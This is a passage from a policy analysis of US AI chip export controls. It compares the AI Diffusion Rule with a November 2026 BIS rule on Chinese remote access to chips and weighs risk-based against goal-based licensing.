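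A stated goal would also help license applicants. Kate Koren described BIS leaders who did not know whether to put security or sales first, which suggests that some delays begin with that uncertainty. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that he expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. He considers the uncertainty a bigger problem than the delays: "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits". If a company knew which goal its project had to serve, it could design the project to serve that goal.

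#### Partners that drift away

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned of a longer-term risk in early 2025. It said the countries that the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped might gradually build a "Third Way", a set of less powerful chips and models that the United States could not cut off. It did not expect these countries to side with China.

They could start with chips for narrow industrial tasks, which are easier to design than an Nvidia competitor. Some could use RISC-V, an open chip design standard that requires no license. They could also build on free Chinese models, which would give China influence even if it supplied no chips. In CSIS's view, being told "you are not allowed to try" causes resentment even in countries that had little chance of leading in AI.

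CSIS thinks American suppliers would keep these customers only under three conditions:

- American security requirements cost less than switching to other technology.
- The alternatives remain too inefficient even for ordinary work.
- Chinese AI technology develops more slowly than Washington expects.

BIS never enforced the caps, so the prediction remains untested. CSIS had also expected the Trump administration to keep the rule and expand it. Nvidia's rising sales to national AI projects do not suggest that customers are leaving, although Malaysia's interest in Huawei fits the warning. But chips take years to develop, so the first signs of a shift away from US chips might not show up in sales.

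If licenses serve only to avoid risk, a country can improve its export controls for years and still not know whether it has done enough. To give partners a goal to work toward, CSIS proposed a middle tier with higher limits and faster approvals for countries that invest heavily in AI and improve their controls. Carnegie similarly wanted the US government to tell other governments that they could earn better treatment.

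### Objections

Strategic goals change with the administration. The Biden administration wanted to keep frontier training in allied countries, and the Trump administration puts more weight on sales, but a data center stays in use longer than either administration stays in office. Risk reviews are not much more stable. In January 2026, BIS dropped the presumption of denial for H200 sales to China, although the chip had not changed. If BIS had to publish its goal, a new administration could still change it, but buyers would at least see the change.

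Bargaining also invites favoritism. Officials can more easily find a reason to approve a friend's project when they can accept a wider range of concessions. A university in Bangkok can't match a large company's offer to build a factory in Ohio. The exports program carries a similar risk, because the Commerce Secretary selects the consortia that get priority in license reviews. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by IT之家, the administration is also planning a list of more than 25 "national champions", which could include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

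Heim and O'Keefe's narrower version of leverage partly answers the concern about favoritism. If the government asks only for security measures, every applicant can offer the same thing and an inspector can check it. Case-by-case risk review also leaves officials plenty of room for favoritism, since they rarely have to explain why one buyer seemed more trustworthy than another. Neither point helps much if the government wants investment or diplomatic support, the concessions a president is most likely to ask for.

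The United States can approve a refused order next year, but it cannot recover chips that have reached China or take back a model trained on them. BIS could reduce this risk by approving large orders in stages, say 5,000 of the Thai company's chips now and the rest after six months of inspections. Refusals can also have lasting effects, because if the company installs Huawei chips and retrains its staff, it may not switch back to American chips when BIS later approves its order.

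Officials may also be unable to tell whether they are getting a good deal. Nobody knows how much the United States gains when Thai banks use American chips. Carnegie warns that officials who underestimate their leverage will give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, such as soybean purchases, and that partners will walk away if officials overestimate it. Carnegie also doubts that the State and Commerce Departments have enough staff to negotiate dozens of deals while making thousands of licensing decisions.

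Supporters of a goal-based approach can reply that risk is also hard to measure. Epoch's high estimate of smuggled computing power is more than five times its low estimate. But officials can investigate a buyer's owners and customers, while they have no comparable way to find out how one sale will affect Thailand's loyalties in 2035. The objection is strong against broad goals such as influence, but weaker against numerical goals such as the share of the world's AI chips that Chinese companies can use.

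### The best defense of caution

Thoughtful defenders of caution argue that licensing officers should not be making foreign policy, not that every doubt should lead to a refusal. Officers have a few weeks for each case and know more about the buyer than about world politics. If they may approve a doubtful sale because it serves some larger purpose, every applicant will claim that its sale does. Lobbying is harder when officers ask only whether the chips might be misused.

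Cautious licensing also does little harm to American companies while the chip shortage lasts. Most of the harm falls on the refused buyer and its country, and CSIS's warning is about how they might respond.

This defense is strong for large orders from buyers with unclear owners, where a mistake could give a Chinese developer a whole training cluster. It is much weaker for small orders and for companies that have already passed inspections. It also does not settle who decides how much risk is too much. BIS has to set a threshold, and it cannot choose between 12 million and 120 million TPP without some idea of what it wants to prevent.

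The two approaches can therefore work at different levels, with the government choosing the goal when it writes a rule and licensing officers checking whether a particular buyer meets the conditions. This would keep most of the bargaining out of individual cases, but it would require clearer rules than BIS has usually written.

### What a goal-based rule would have to specify

Such a rule would need a stated aim that takes priority over any others it might conflict with, and a plausible way for the license requirement to achieve that aim. It would also need a measure that could show failure, and stated conditions under which the government would tighten, relax or end the rule.

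BIS can write measurable conditions, such as the 50% limit on H200 shipments to China. But that limit measures how sales are divided between Chinese and American customers, not whether the sales make the United States safer.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep frontier training in the United States and close allies while spreading American AI | Stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls through third countries |
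| Mechanism | Country caps, with more room for companies that accept security standards | Licenses for data centers with large Chinese customers and for most buyers in five more countries |
| Measure | Limits on the location of chips, with a public count against each country's cap | Monthly reports on shipments to American companies; no target in BIS's announcement or summary |
| Condition for change | Caps set through 2027 and doubled after security assurances | Power to add countries and penalize those that tolerate evasion |

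#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule had a clear aim, but Carnegie describes it as a compromise among the three camps, which favored control, promotion and leverage. Its mechanism suited the control goal fairly well, since training a frontier model requires a large cluster. Its treatment of Poland suited that goal less well. Carnegie saw little risk of smuggling there and wanted to move Poland into the favored group, along with Israel and the whole European Union.

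The rule's many numbers would have been hard to interpret. According to industry data cited by CSIS, the world's AI data centers were already distributed roughly as the rule required of American companies with universal status. If the American and partner countries' shares had stayed the same, BIS could have credited the rule only by showing that they would have fallen without it. Such a fall was possible, because forecasts had Malaysia's data center capacity growing from 0.1 GW in 2023 to about 3.5 GW in 2027.

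The rule provided for some changes but did not set out how countries could join the favored group. Its caps would have become tighter in practice as chips improved. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s have the same computing power as about 13,000 GB300s, and it recommended revising the limits every year. Carnegie wanted the limit for orders that need no license to start at about 300 H100s instead of 1,700, then double annually for three years.

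#### The November 2026 rule

The November rule has a narrower aim, which makes it easier to judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips abroad. The control on large rentals is well suited to that aim. It also resembles Chatham House's April proposal to limit computing power and check who uses advanced systems through the cloud.

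The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states a second aim: the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". The exemption for American companies partly serves this aim, but the license requirement for a Thai telecom company works against it. BIS does not explain which aim takes priority.

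The BIS officials who decide on licenses may not know either, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS staff will have to guess how the offices that designed the policy would weigh a doubtful case.

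Suppliers' monthly reports and license applications will give BIS much of the data it needs to measure the results. It could publish how much computing power Chinese companies rent under license and how often inspectors find chips missing. Without a target, however, BIS could use either success or failure to argue for keeping the rule. If inspectors found few missing chips, it could say that the controls were working, and if they found many, that it needed stricter ones.

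The provisions for change would mostly tighten the controls. BIS's summary does not explain how a country could get off the list, so Singapore has offered to help with inspections without knowing what it would gain. As chips become more powerful, fewer of them will also be needed to exceed the 12 million TPP threshold. It takes 86 of Nvidia's new R200s, compared with 758 H100s. Keeping the threshold fixed makes sense if BIS wants to limit the total computing power that Chinese companies can rent. If it only wants to stop them from training frontier models, the threshold should rise as those models need more computing power.

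Companies and governments can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, which expects the threshold to be one of the main issues. Singapore could ask in a comment what it would have to do to come off the list.
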